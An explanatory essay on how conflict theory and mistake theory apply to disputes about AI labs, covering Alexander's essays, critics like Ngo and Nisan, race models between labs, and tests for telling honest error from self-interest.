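# Conflict theory and mistake theory in disputes about AI

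## What conflict theory and mistake theory are

Conflict theory and mistake theory are two ways of explaining why people disagree about politics. According to mistake theory, people want roughly the same things and disagree mainly because some of them are wrong about how to get there, so the remedy is evidence and debate. According to conflict theory, people disagree mainly because their interests are opposed, and power, organisation and enforcement decide who gets what they want. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised the terms in January 2018 with *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, an essay about politics in general on his site, Slate Star Codex. Others have since applied the distinction to artificial intelligence, where people constantly argue about whether a company is wrong or merely self-interested.

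### A lab that says building fast is safer

In February 2023, OpenAI published a statement on how it planned to build artificial general intelligence, which it described as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It said it would act as if the risks were existential. It also said it would keep building and releasing stronger systems. It argued that society adjusts better when change is gradual, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

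Alexander answered in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his second blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thought the published reasoning was thin, so he guessed at three fuller arguments behind it.

- **The race.** Safety research is worth most late on, when there are dangerous systems to study. A careful company with a two-year lead should save that lead for then, and to keep it the company has to run at full speed now.
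- **Compute.** If researchers use up the easy algorithmic improvements early, further progress will depend on buying more chips, which is slow and hard to hide. If they leave those improvements lying around, a moderately superhuman AI could find them itself and become far more capable before anyone noticed.
- **The fire alarm.** Sooner or later an AI will do something frightening enough to provoke a serious public response. Better that this happens five years before the real danger than five months before.

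He was sceptical of all three. OpenAI's lead in language models had lasted a few months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. The alignment researchers he talked to (people who work on making AI systems do what humans intend) were already fully occupied with existing models. The plan also required the companies to start behaving responsibly just when their lead was worth the most money. And a company that took adjusting in steps seriously would wait between releases for society to catch up, which OpenAI was not doing.

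Up to this point Alexander had treated OpenAI as a colleague who got a hard question wrong. He then considered that OpenAI might be a normal corporation that wants to make money and puts out pleasant statements to defuse criticism. He wrote that he hated this conclusion and wanted to think the best of everyone. But the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had recently collapsed in a fraud, and its founder had also been likeable and promised to do good. If OpenAI is mainly after money, Alexander's rebuttals hardly matter, because a company that expects to profit from speed will not slow down when a blogger shows that leads don't last.

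A year later, Alexander had more evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking $7 trillion, largely to expand the supply of AI chips. Altman had earlier defended OpenAI's pace by saying it avoided a "compute overhang", a build-up of unused computing power that would let AI progress jump suddenly. Greatly expanding the chip supply undercuts that defence. Alexander concluded on Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI did care about safety, but only as far as safety was compatible with scaling up as fast as possible, which would make the defence neither an honest mistake nor a plain lie.

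People still make this argument, although the models that first prompted it have been superseded. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence, because only powerful, aligned AI will be able to protect infrastructure from hostile AI. He also warned against making this an excuse for recklessness, and wanted mandatory safety standards. Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, has used a related argument. When it loosened its safety rules, chief science officer Jared Kaplan said that halting training alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

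Some of the people doing the work describe it differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic that September. Coxon said that its staff understood the dangers well and were locked in a race regardless. Samuel Marks, who still worked there, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations reportedly above $1 trillion. Marks's account is hard to classify as one of honest error, since the people he describes already believe what their critics want them to believe, but it doesn't portray them as villains either.

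### The parties

Alexander belongs to the rationalist community, which formed around the website LessWrong, his blogs and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was early to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Much of the field of AI safety grew out of this community.

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

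Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with little regulation. Some call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. The best known of these is Guillaume Verdon, who founded the company Extropic and posts as "Beff Jezos".

Regulators are the legislators and agencies that write and enforce rules for the industry. In the United States they work at both the state and federal level, and companies have preferences about which level regulates them. The campaign group ControlAI points out in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that OpenAI spent 2025 pushing to override state AI rules, then endorsed state legislation in Illinois in spring 2026.

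People from different camps can take the same side. In November 2026, Verdon, an accelerationist, and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacked Anthropic's reputation for safety. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) listed Verdon alongside Nobel and Turing prize winners.

### Politics as medicine, politics as war

Alexander's 2018 essay began as a reply to the magazine *Jacobite*, which had claimed that socialists never talk about technical problems of government, such as how to align officials' incentives with the public's, because they expect ideology to solve them. Alexander tried to imagine how a Marxist would respond, and remembered a distinction he had seen from a commenter with the username no_bear_so_low, whom he credited with the idea. Pablo and Leo (2022), who edited a reference page on the subject for the Effective Altruism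 Forum, date the commenter's original post to 2017.

In Alexander's account, mistake theorists see the State as a sick patient and everyone in politics as a doctor arguing over the diagnosis and the cure. Conflict theorists see politics as a war between blocs over whether the State exists to enrich the elites or to help the people. Most of the essay applies these two views to particular questions.

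For a mistake theorist, debate is like doctors discussing a patient. Each brings different expertise, and the patient does best if they pool it. Winning any one argument matters less than preserving the conditions in which debate tends to reach the truth. For a conflict theorist, debate is more like an employee asking a boss for a raise. They can exchange reasons, but both know that they are on opposite sides and that bargaining power will settle the matter, so a boss who keeps appealing to moral principle is probably offering a bad deal.

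Mistake theorists like research showing that well-meant policies backfire, and they conclude that policy needs experts. Conflict theorists see this as a convenient excuse. Alexander caricatures the expert as someone hired to explain, with a glossy slide deck, that taking a little money from the rich would cause the Yellowstone supervolcano to erupt. A reader could see OpenAI's case for speed as either a surprising truth about a complicated system or the same kind of convenient excuse.

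Mistake theorists and conflict theorists also disagree about how much passion helps. Mistake theorists argue that it doesn't help solve a hard problem, just as someone shouting "lupus" outside the office doesn't help two doctors with a difficult case. Conflict theorists reply that the powerful already work together effectively, and that everyone else will win only by uniting, which depends more on organisers and protesters than on clever people.

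Mistake theorists compare restricting free speech to a drug company owning a hospital and firing any doctor who prescribes a competitor's pills, which would drive away any sane patient. Conflict theorists compare their opponents' speech to leaflets dropped by enemy planes telling troops to surrender, and see no duty to hand them round. The two also disagree about whether it matters who paid for an argument. A mistake theorist evaluates the argument and ignores the billionaire who funded it, while a conflict theorist thinks the billionaire's involvement is what matters most.

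Mistake theorists who lose patience with democracy think voters know too little, and they daydream about technocracy, meaning government by insulated experts. Conflict theorists get frustrated because special interests can buy elections, and their daydream is revolution. Each side thinks the other's daydream is stupid. Mistake theorists argue that after a revolution the new rulers would face the same policy problems with no new options, and that if they had good answers, they could have tested them beforehand. Conflict theorists object that the powerful will bribe or ignore the technocrats, so the fight against the powerful has to come first.

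Alexander noted that the dichotomy was related to an older one in sociology. EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* identifies the older one as the contrast between sociological conflict theory and structural functionalism, the view that institutions persist because they help hold society together. The match is loose, because the sociologists were explaining how societies work and Alexander was explaining why people in them disagree. LessWrong's *Conflict vs Mistake* gives Karl Marx, who blamed society's ills on class conflict, as its example of a conflict theorist. Its example of a mistake theorist is Jeremy Bentham, who hoped to improve social measures with a formula for calculating their value.

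### Charity, Hanlon's razor and when to punish

Each theory also explains the people who hold the other one. Conflict theorists see mistake theorists as part of the enemy, or at best as neutrals whose neutrality helps the strong. Mistake theorists think conflict theorists have made a mistake, and in particular that they never learned two rules of thumb, the principle of charity and Hanlon's razor. The first is to read an opponent's words and motives in the most reasonable way the evidence allows. The second is never to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains.

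Hanlon's razor favors mistake theory more strongly than the principle of charity does. Under the principle of charity, Alexander had to construct OpenAI's best arguments before he considered its profits, but the principle no longer applies if the evidence rules out the generous reading. Hanlon's razor attributes every close case to error, and there are many close cases because almost any self-serving act could also have been a blunder. The LessWrong page calls the razor a clear bias toward mistake theory.

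The same page uses game theory to show why the choice matters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players decide each round whether to cooperate or defect. Either player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player using the strategy "tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players who never make mistakes will cooperate indefinitely. If they occasionally make mistakes, one accidental defection leads to a retaliation, which leads to another, and in the long run they cooperate only about half the time. A more forgiving player, who always copies cooperation but copies defection only, for example, nine times in ten, can end the cycle of retaliation while still discouraging defection.

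If people defect on purpose, as a conflict theorist suspects, they will respond to incentives, so punishing them encourages everyone to cooperate. Punishment is pointless if they defect by accident, and it may start a feud. Someone faces a similar choice when deciding whether to sue an AI company over a broken promise or send it a helpful memo.

### Easy and hard versions, and Alexander's verdict

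Alexander then split each theory in two. Easy mistake theorists think our problems come from stupid people making simple errors, like denying the evidence on global warming. Hard mistake theorists think the questions are complicated and the evidence is insufficient, as with the conflicting studies of the minimum wage. Easy conflict theorists see cartoon villains who want evil things. Hard conflict theorists see a clash between different but comprehensible worldviews, for example between people who would end poverty by spreading modern industrial civilisation and people who would preserve traditional cultures, even with their flaws.

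Any of the four explanations could fit a lab that builds AI fast. Its leaders may not have followed the arguments about risk, or they may have followed them and reached a different conclusion on a question nobody can yet settle. They may be knowingly risking other people's lives for money. Or they may value AI's potential benefits to people alive today more than their critics do, and accept more danger to get them. So even if a critic rules out greed, the dispute may still be a conflict over values.

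Alexander described his own blog as a centre of hard mistake theory, but admitted that he had been wrong, and inconsistent, to treat conflict theorists as though they were making an easy mistake and only needed to be told to be charitable. He thought conflict theory was "probably a less helpful way of viewing the world in general", but said that both theories could be partly true and that he was less sure of himself than before.

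Five days later, after many objections from commenters, he conceded in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that he had caricatured both theories and that everyone combines them in some proportion. He suggested that people really differ in what they treat as background. For example, one person sees government as people helping one another, with some corruption as noise, while another sees it as a system for distributing favours that sometimes feeds the hungry as a by-product.

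By early 2025 he was firmer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* he called simple versions of conflict theory "clearly wrong", partly because of free riding. Suppose a tax cut would save a rich person $50,000 a year. If a million others are already campaigning for it, one more changes nothing, so a selfish person shouldn't bother to join them. He argued that politics is driven by people adopting the positions that make them feel good about themselves, and then sincerely believing them. This is motivated reasoning, which is honest but biased toward a convenient answer, and strong enough evidence can correct it.

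He allowed an exception for anyone powerful enough to tip a coalition alone, and suggested Elon Musk as an example. That exception is large in AI. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and a single law or a few months' lead can be worth billions to one of them, so each has strong reason to act for itself rather than leave the effort to others.

### What Alexander's readers believed

The day after the 2018 essay, Alexander published *SSC Survey Data On Models Of Political Conflict* on Slate Star Codex. An existing survey of his readers had asked whether intellectual failure or moral failure better explains why some people are wrong about politics. About 80% of readers chose intellectual failure, compared with only about 60% of users of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Alexander had predicted the gap, but he had reservations about the accuracy of the Mechanical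 Turk survey.

He also grouped the readers by their politics and combined several survey questions into a rough score from 0 (most inclined to mistake theory) to 1 (most inclined to conflict theory).

| Readers' politics | Chose intellectual failure | Combined conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 87% | 0.27 |
| Liberal | 81% | 0.26 |
| Neoreactionary | 77% | 0.34 |
| Social democratic | 74% | 0.35 |
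| Conservative | 72% | 0.30 |
| Alt-right | 65% | 0.43 |
| Marxist | 62% | 0.54 |

The left and right differ less on this question than the factions within each side differ from one another. Even among the Marxists, a clear majority attributed disagreement to intellectual error. That may reflect who reads a blog like Alexander's as much as what Marxists in general think.

Alexander called the question only one of the closest he had, and said he would have framed it differently after writing the essay. The word "moral" is the problem because, as a reader named dansimonicouldbewrong commented, one can see politics as an unavoidable contest between interest groups without thinking any of them wicked. Someone who believes that OpenAI rushes because its investors want a return, and who would expect the same of any company in its place, has a conflict theory of OpenAI but no moral complaint. That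 person might well have ticked "intellectual failure" on this survey. The 80% is better evidence that Alexander's readers were reluctant to call opponents bad people than that they tended to overlook interests. It also doesn't show how they judged AI companies in particular.

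## Criticisms of the distinction and two tests for applying it

### The public choice objection

Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex answered a complaint that socialists never talk about principal-agent problems, rent-seeking or aligning incentives. A principal-agent problem arises when someone hired to act for other people acts for himself instead, like a minister who steers a contract to a friend. Rent-seeking is using political influence to get money without producing anything. Both ideas are central to public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians and officials as self-interested. Alexander treated all of this as mistake theory. In his telling, the economist who knows this literature resembles a doctor scolding a colleague for not having read the latest paper.

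A Tumblr user called unknought thought Alexander had it backwards, and Alexander reprinted the objection in his follow-up post on Slate Star Codex. Unknought wrote that socialists discuss these problems constantly, and that each of the concepts describes people in power doing damage because they want something different from everyone else, which is what conflict theory is supposed to be about. Alexander's example of the hospital owned by a drug company had the same fault. A patient who finds out who owns it has learned that his doctor's advice serves somebody else, and he has good reason to stop treating it as an honest opinion. LessWrong's *Conflict vs Mistake* gives unknought some support. It notes that economics assumes people choose rationally, which leads more naturally to conflict theories, because if people seldom make mistakes, a bad policy that lasts must benefit someone.

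Another Tumblr user criticized the example of the expert with the glossy slide deck. The user argued that the expert's slides give the public mistaken beliefs, so even someone who thinks he is a hired hand still has to prove him wrong. The user, who wrongly believed Alexander was affiliated with MIRI, added that pointing to the $1,627,000 MIRI had received from the investor Peter Thiel would achieve nothing unless someone also showed that Alexander's claims were false.

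Alexander accepted all of this as fair criticism of how he had described the two theories, but he defended the distinction by drawing it in a different place. He wrote that any mistake theorist who denied that self-interested parties exist would be an idiot, and he thought most people already agreed that special interests had seized the government. In his view, the two theories still differ over whether to treat corruption or public service as the noise in the system. He suggested asking the same thing about individuals, namely how much of a person is devoted to the interests of their class, race or region, and how much to truth and doing good.

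Alexander also thought the two camps want different things from a conflict. Mistake theorists see themselves as referees, looking for rules that make the fight unnecessary. Freedom of religion removes the need to fight over whose religion rules, and federalism lets each side govern its own way in different places. People who disagree about school vouchers can agree to let unbiased scientists run a study and accept the result. Conflict theorists just want to win, and most of the ones Alexander had met thought that avoiding the fight would favor the enemy. He counted public choice theory as mistake theory because its practitioners try to design the rules of political conflict from above.

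This reply saves the distinction but changes its meaning. Alexander began with a claim about why people disagree and ended with one about what they want to do about it, and a person's view of the first doesn't determine their view of the second. Someone can think every lobbyist is selfish and still prefer to mediate, or think the other side is honestly wrong and still decide to defeat it because there is no time to persuade it.

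John Schilling, another commenter, offered a version closer to the original. In it, mistake theorists can accept that plutocrats really are trying to enrich themselves at the expense of the poor. They hold that a negotiated deal is best for everyone in almost every real conflict, and that the balance of power already narrows the range of plausible deals, so the mistake is to fight instead of bargaining. Schilling conceded that dealing with people who insist on fighting sometimes produces solutions that look like plain conflict.

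A commenter called Doug described how a mistake turns into a conflict. Medicare, the American public health insurer for the elderly, sets prices for medical procedures and gets some of them badly wrong. If it overpays for an operation, medical students compete to enter that specialty, companies buy the equipment, and whole towns come to depend on the income. Ten years later, correcting the error means fighting wealthy and respected people who stand to lose a lot.

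### Ngo's defence of conflict theory

*In defence of conflict theory*, published by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2018) about three weeks after Alexander's essay, disputes Alexander's verdict that conflict theory is less helpful than mistake theory. Ngo argues that mistake theorists can only do their work after conflict theorists have done most of the hard part. Experts can usefully debate a policy once people are willing to discuss it and either some powerful people or a great many ordinary ones care enough to implement the answer. Until then, anyone who raises the issue faces much stronger opponents.

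Ngo's main example is democracy. Mistake theorists are drawn to rule by experts, but hereditary monarchs were far better educated than their subjects, and it took three centuries of struggle to curb their power. Today people can reasonably disagree about the effects of a high minimum wage or affirmative action. There was no such uncertainty about ending slavery or giving minorities the vote, yet ending slavery in America took a civil war. Ngo thought that global warming, factory farming and closed borders were still at the stage of political struggle. If campaigners won on factory farming, experts would then face difficult questions, such as whether animals kept in humane conditions have lives worth living.

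Ngo also wanted a less belligerent picture of conflict theorists. They can expect people in power to grow complacent or corrupt, and see protests and impeachments as routine ways to correct this, without wanting a revolution. They also don't have to treat everyone outside their camp as an enemy. For example, he thought Switzerland was wrong to stay out of the Second World War, since Hitler would probably not have left it alone after winning, but that the Allies would have wasted their strength trying to crush it.

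Pablo and Leo note that a mistake theorist could reply that conflict theory is poorly equipped to answer the question of whether to fight entrenched interests or look for a less confrontational solution. Ngo's examples also obscure a problem with movements, which need a simple story to hold their members together and tend to drop facts that don't fit it. A movement that wins may then base its policy on that story.

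Hindsight makes Ngo's argument look easier to apply than it is. Nearly everyone now agrees that abolition was right, so the question left is how it won. In a live dispute, people still disagree about whether the gain is obvious. A campaigner who is sure that AI companies need strict rules will think the remaining job is to overpower the companies, while a researcher who doubts that anyone yet knows which rules would work has a reason to keep talking to them.

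### Growing the pie and dividing it

Bargaining theory can help explain why the same person might reason like a mistake theorist in one dispute and a conflict theorist in the next. *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* (Nisan, 2020) plots every possible outcome for two players on a graph, with one player's payoff on each axis. The upper right edge is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither player can gain unless the other loses. Any outcome can be described by its surplus, meaning how close it lies to the frontier, and its allocation, meaning how far it favours one player over the other.

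A player can propose to maximise the surplus first, moving toward the frontier, and discuss the allocation later, which Nisan called mistake theory. Or a player can insist on fixing the allocation first, settling where along the frontier they will end up, which Nisan called conflict theory. Players who expect to be in a stronger bargaining position once the surplus has grown should put off negotiating the allocation, while those who expect to be weaker should negotiate it now and may threaten to wreck the whole deal to get a better share.

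Nisan wanted to make the threatening strategy appealing to mistake theorists, so he imagined negotiating over billions of human lives with an AI that wants only paperclips. Cooperating with the AI might be efficient, but threatening not to makes sense if it would save a few more people. Mistake theory then looks a little sinister, since it can be a way to get others to cooperate before they extract any concessions. Nisan admitted that the model was unfair to mistake theorists because it leaves out educating decision-makers and building institutions.

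Comments on Nisan's post show how allocating first can go wrong. In March 2020, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which limited new office space in proportion to the amount of new affordable housing. Nisan offered it as a case of housing advocates locking in a good allocation early. A commenter replied that fees from office construction were a major source of money for affordable housing, so the limit would leave the city with less office space and less affordable housing.

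Another commenter found the talk of "first" and "second" confusing and proposed dropping it. In this version, a conflict theorist believes that most possible outcomes already lie close to the frontier, so every apparent blunder benefits somebody. A mistake theorist believes that everyone has a lot to win or lose. This form is more useful because people can investigate it case by case. It also helps explain why accelerationists, who promise abundance for all, and their opponents, who warn of extinction for all, both ask everyone to cooperate now and settle the details later. Both groups believe a huge surplus is at stake. A worker whose job AI may take over has good reason to refuse. Workers can bargain today partly because employers need their labour, and they may have lost that advantage by the time there is more to divide.

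### Mechanism design as a third approach

Mechanism design means designing rules so that self-interested people produce a good outcome. For example, when two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose a piece first. The cutter divides the cake evenly to get as much as possible, so the rule works even if neither child cares about fairness.

Whether mechanism design counts as mistake theory or conflict theory depends on the definition. If conflict theory means blaming problems on bad people, mechanism design is mistake theory, because its practitioners blame no one and treat the problem as technical. But mechanism design starts from the same premise as conflict theory if conflict theory means tracing disagreement to opposed interests. It is easier to count mechanism design as a third approach, which assumes self-interest as a conflict theorist would and then relies on expertise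 as a mistake theorist would.

Jan Samohýl, another of Alexander's commenters, described the same attitude in computer security. Security engineers assume the worst about everyone's intentions and try to build systems that don't require trusting anyone. Samohýl favoured direct democracy because he didn't think politicians could be trusted either. Alexander found this odd, since he associated mistake theorists with a fear that demagogues would sabotage direct democracy.

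The approach also addresses a concern raised by a commenter called Fluffy Buffalo, who compared politics to a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Treating opponents as honestly mistaken works well if everyone does it, but one faction that refuses all compromise can then win more than it should, and the others learn to copy it. Good rules can penalize that refusal.

Mechanism design usually needs a political victory before it can start, much as Ngo would have predicted. Somebody has to adopt the new rules and enforce them, and those who profit from the old rules will resist. People also distrust whoever offers to write the new ones. As an example of how a conflict theorist would really answer the complaint about socialists, Alexander chose an article in *The Baffler* which held that public choice theory was racist. Economists may see themselves as impartial, but their critics had concluded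 that they were on the other side.

### Cause, sincerity and remedy

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: what causes the disagreement, whether the other side believes what it says, and what would change the outcome. In the caricature of mistake theory, people disagree because of errors, are sincere, and will be persuaded by evidence. In the caricature of conflict theory, they disagree because of interests, are lying, and will yield only to power. Real disputes often combine answers from both.

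| Kind of dispute | Cause | Sincere? | What may change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A false or missing fact | Yes | Evidence |
| Motivated reasoning | An interest that biases how someone weighs the facts | Yes | Very strong evidence, or removing the interest |
| Clash of values | Different aims, or different weights on the same aims | Yes | Bargaining or a vote |
| Open self-interest | Opposed interests | Yes | Payment, rules or pressure |
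| Lying | Opposed interests | No | Exposure and enforcement |

The commenter Butlerian thought the whole distinction came down to sincerity. People who believe there are no shills in a discussion talk openly and may change their minds. If they suspect shills, they read the other side's arguments only to find weaknesses. Another commenter, bosun_of_industry, noticed that people commonly treat disagreements within their own group as mistakes and disagreements with outsiders as conflicts.

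Alexander replied that, apart from lobbyists and public relations staff, he almost never thinks anyone is a shill in the strong sense of not believing their own arguments. A think tank with an agenda can hire people who already agree with it. He offered himself as evidence that people don't argue only for their own financial interests, since he had consistently supported letting psychologists prescribe drugs even though competition for doctors was the biggest threat to his income. He added that if people are sincerely biased, correcting the bias could change their politics, which sounds a lot like mistake theory.

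*Some Remarks on the Nature of Political Conflict*, another reply from the same debate, extends this argument. Critics of mistake theory often cite the tobacco companies, which hired scientists to spread misinformation about smoking and cancer, but according to the post this case supports mistake theory. It relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people reach moral judgements by intuition and justify them afterwards, mainly to influence others, though discussion sometimes changes their minds. The post argues that everyone rationalises this way, including the critics, and that someone who treats debate as war loses the best protection against ending up like the tobacco companies.

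That is good advice for an individual, but it applies less well to a company. An executive who sincerely doubts the evidence on smoking may have risen because of that doubt. If someone convinces him, the company can promote someone else who still doubts it. Everyone involved may be honest, even though who is in charge still depends on the company's interest.

Persuasion can also change people's beliefs without changing the policy they support. In his 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander observed that opponents of action on climate change moved from saying that warming was fake, to saying that humans weren't causing it, to saying that it wasn't bad enough to be worth stopping. He argued that each position annoyed liberal experts about equally, so people could swap one for another and get the same satisfaction. He counted this as one reason persuasion is possible, but all three positions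 lead to the same policy. Motivated reasoning therefore falls between the two theories. An interest causes it, but the reasoner is sincere, and evidence may or may not be enough to change what they do. Watching what people do after they change their minds helps show whether it was enough.

### The persuasion test

The persuasion test is whether an actor would behave differently if its factual beliefs were corrected but its incentives stayed the same. If so, mistaken beliefs caused the behavior, and the remedy is evidence. Otherwise, somebody has to change the incentives.

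In an invented example, a lab is deciding whether to launch a new AI model. The lab would gain 10 from the launch, and society as a whole would gain 20, including the lab's 10. There is some chance that the model causes a disaster, with a loss to society of 1,000. The lab would bear 10% of that loss, or 100, and other people would bear the rest.

If the probability of disaster is *p*, the lab expects to gain 10 − 100*p*, so it launches whenever *p* is below 10%. Society expects to gain 20 − 1,000*p*, so it should refuse the launch whenever *p* is above 2%. Suppose the lab believes the risk is only 1%, and someone then shows it the true figure.

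| True risk | Lab's expected gain | Society's expected gain | What the lab does once it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9 | +10 | Launches, and society benefits |
| 5% | +5 | −30 | Launches anyway |
| 15% | −5 | −130 | Holds back |

If the true risk is 15%, correcting the lab's belief is enough to stop the launch, because launching would harm the lab itself. If the true risk is 5%, the lab still underestimated it by a factor of five, and its staff may have been sincere. But the error doesn't explain the launch, because the lab would have launched even if it had known the true risk. A critic who shows that a company made a factual mistake hasn't yet shown that the mistake affected its decision.

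The lab is equally selfish in every row of the table, so there is no general answer to whether it is mistaken or self-interested. Nootropic Cormorant, one of Alexander's Marxist readers, similarly asked whether the labels suit people and ideologies at all, or only particular situations and debates.

A mechanism designer would change the lab's share of the cost. If the law made the lab bear half the cost of any disaster, it would lose 500 and would launch only when the risk was below 2%, as society would want. Half is the right share here because the lab also receives half of the gain. If it bore the full cost but still received only half of the gain, it would refuse any launch with a risk above 1%, including some that society should welcome.

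Nobody can rerun history to see whether better-informed executives would have acted differently, so the test needs a substitute. The best is an occasion when a company learned something important while its incentives stayed the same, for instance when its own researchers found a danger shortly before a launch. If the company then delayed the launch, its beliefs mattered. The test also assumes that people will accept the correction. A motivated reasoner might be almost impossible to convince, even if being convinced would change their behavior a great deal.

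### If everyone would die, or a rival would launch anyway

Many people in AI safety fear a disaster that would kill everyone, including the lab's leaders, so the lab could not leave most of the harm to other people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leaders value their own lives and those of the people they love at 1,000, while the lab's gain from launching stays at 10. They would refuse any risk above 1%, whereas in the earlier example they accepted any risk below 10%. Correcting their beliefs about the risk would therefore be a far more effective remedy, which may be why people who worry about extinction put so much effort into persuasion.

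Some conflict remains because society also has more to lose. If everyone's lives together are worth 1,000,000 on the same scale, society should refuse a risk above 0.002%. A lab that understands the danger perfectly will still launch when the risk is between 0.002% and 1%.

A rival can undo the effect of persuasion. Suppose the original disaster, which costs the lab 100, is now 20% likely. A rival is about to launch an equally dangerous model, and a second launch would add nothing to the risk. The lab faces an expected loss of 20 whether or not it launches, but it gains 10 by launching, so it should launch. The same reasoning applies at any level of risk, including a risk of extinction.

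The outlook is less bleak across the full set of choices. The table shows the lab's expected gain, assuming each lab gains 10 from launching, regardless of what the other does.

| | Rival holds back | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | 0 | −20 |
| **Lab launches** | −10 | −10 |

The lab does best by doing whatever the rival does. If both labs know the risk and trust each other to hold back, neither has a reason to launch. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A lab in this position needs a reliable way to check on its rival more than it needs another report about the danger.

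With slightly different assumptions, trust isn't enough either. Suppose each launch carries an independent 8% chance of disaster. A lab can expect to gain 2 if it launches alone, lose 8 if only its rival launches, and lose about 5 if both launch. Each lab does better by launching, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither launched. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the labs might welcome a law that bound them both.

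*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for countries racing as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, then rejects that case. It argues that racers overestimate the benefits, sacrifice safety for speed, and make their opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a country that races has misjudged its own interests, and persuasion could work after all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

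*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why leaders might race regardless of the danger. Waiting is normally better when an investment is risky and hard to reverse. But if leaders believe that coming second would be an infinite loss, they will rationally remove safeguards to go faster. No estimate of the danger can outweigh an infinite loss, so arguing with them about safety is useless, though arguing about how much they would really lose by coming second might work. A critic therefore has to decide which beliefs to correct before applying the persuasion test. "Someone else would do it anyway" is also a factual belief, and it gives anyone who wants to launch a very convenient justification.

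Economists have begun to model the race in more detail. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop their technology, from a full pause to maximum speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms are level with each other, they both pause when they are slightly beyond what is safe and both race when they are far beyond it. Faster safety research doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since in one version of the model a racing equilibrium exists even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

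*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews this literature, including a model of this design by the economists Fudenberg and Koh. In their model, firms can keep racing forever only if the risk is low, which suggests that convincing firms of a serious danger can matter even when they care only about profit. But firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other, so they need a way to see what the other firm is doing as well as evidence of the danger.

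### The direction-of-error test

The direction-of-error test is based on an actor's record. Honest errors should sometimes help the actor and sometimes hurt it. If a company's errors and broken promises nearly always benefit it, its interests are probably influencing them.

Suppose a firm has made five errors, all in its own favour. If each error was equally likely to go either way, the probability of this is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. If the firm is biased in its own favour, so that each error favours it with probability 0.9, the probability is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The record is therefore about 19 times as likely if the firm is biased. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the firm was biased should now put that chance at a little over 80%.

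This apparently strong evidence is fragile. If only four of the five errors had favoured the firm, the ratio would fall from 19 to about 2. The calculation also requires the errors to be independent. If five forecasts failed because the firm made one wrong assumption about how fast its technology would improve, they should count as one error.

Selective counting does more damage. If the firm made 20 errors, ten in its favour and ten against, a critic looking for bad behaviour might publish only five, all in the firm's favour. A critic could find five such errors among 20 more than 99% of the time even if the firm were unbiased, so the list is almost no evidence of bias. The complete record would be about 27,000 times as likely if errors were equally likely to go either way as if each had a 90% chance of favouring the firm. A company's publicists can mislead people in the same way by publishing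 only the errors that went against it. To avoid selective counting, a critic has to decide what will count before looking at which way each error went.

Researchers have used this test outside AI. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. The cost estimates used to decide whether to build them were systematically too low. They concluded that error couldn't explain this and that lying was the best explanation.

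A one-sided record can show that interests influence people's claims, but it can't show whether those people are lying, because motivated reasoning would produce the same pattern. A response to Flyvbjerg in Access Magazine (2016) suggested that forecasters who are convinced a project is worthwhile subconsciously arrive at the numbers needed to justify it.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Optimism bias in project appraisal* that unbiased forecasts can leave a one-sided record, so such a record may not even show that the forecasts were biased. Suppose planners estimate the cost of many possible projects, with errors in both directions, and build the ones that look cheapest. They are more likely to choose projects whose costs they underestimated, so the finished projects will cost more than forecast on average. Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the highest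 bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value.

To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated choosing 100 projects from a list of 461 Swedish road and rail proposals. They added random errors to the true costs and benefits and picked the projects with the best estimated ratio of benefit to cost. Costs and benefits came out about 15% worse than predicted when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, and about 30% worse when it was 0.5. Studies of real projects had found average cost overruns of between 0% and 50%, so selection alone could plausibly produce overruns of that size. They cautioned that this didn't prove planners were honest.

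The same thing can happen to an AI lab that estimates the risk of each AI model and launches only those that seem safe enough. It will tend to launch the models whose risk it underestimated and shelve the ones whose risk it overestimated, and outsiders see only the launches. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, raising the bar for approval increases the average error among approved projects, so a more cautious lab could look more biased.

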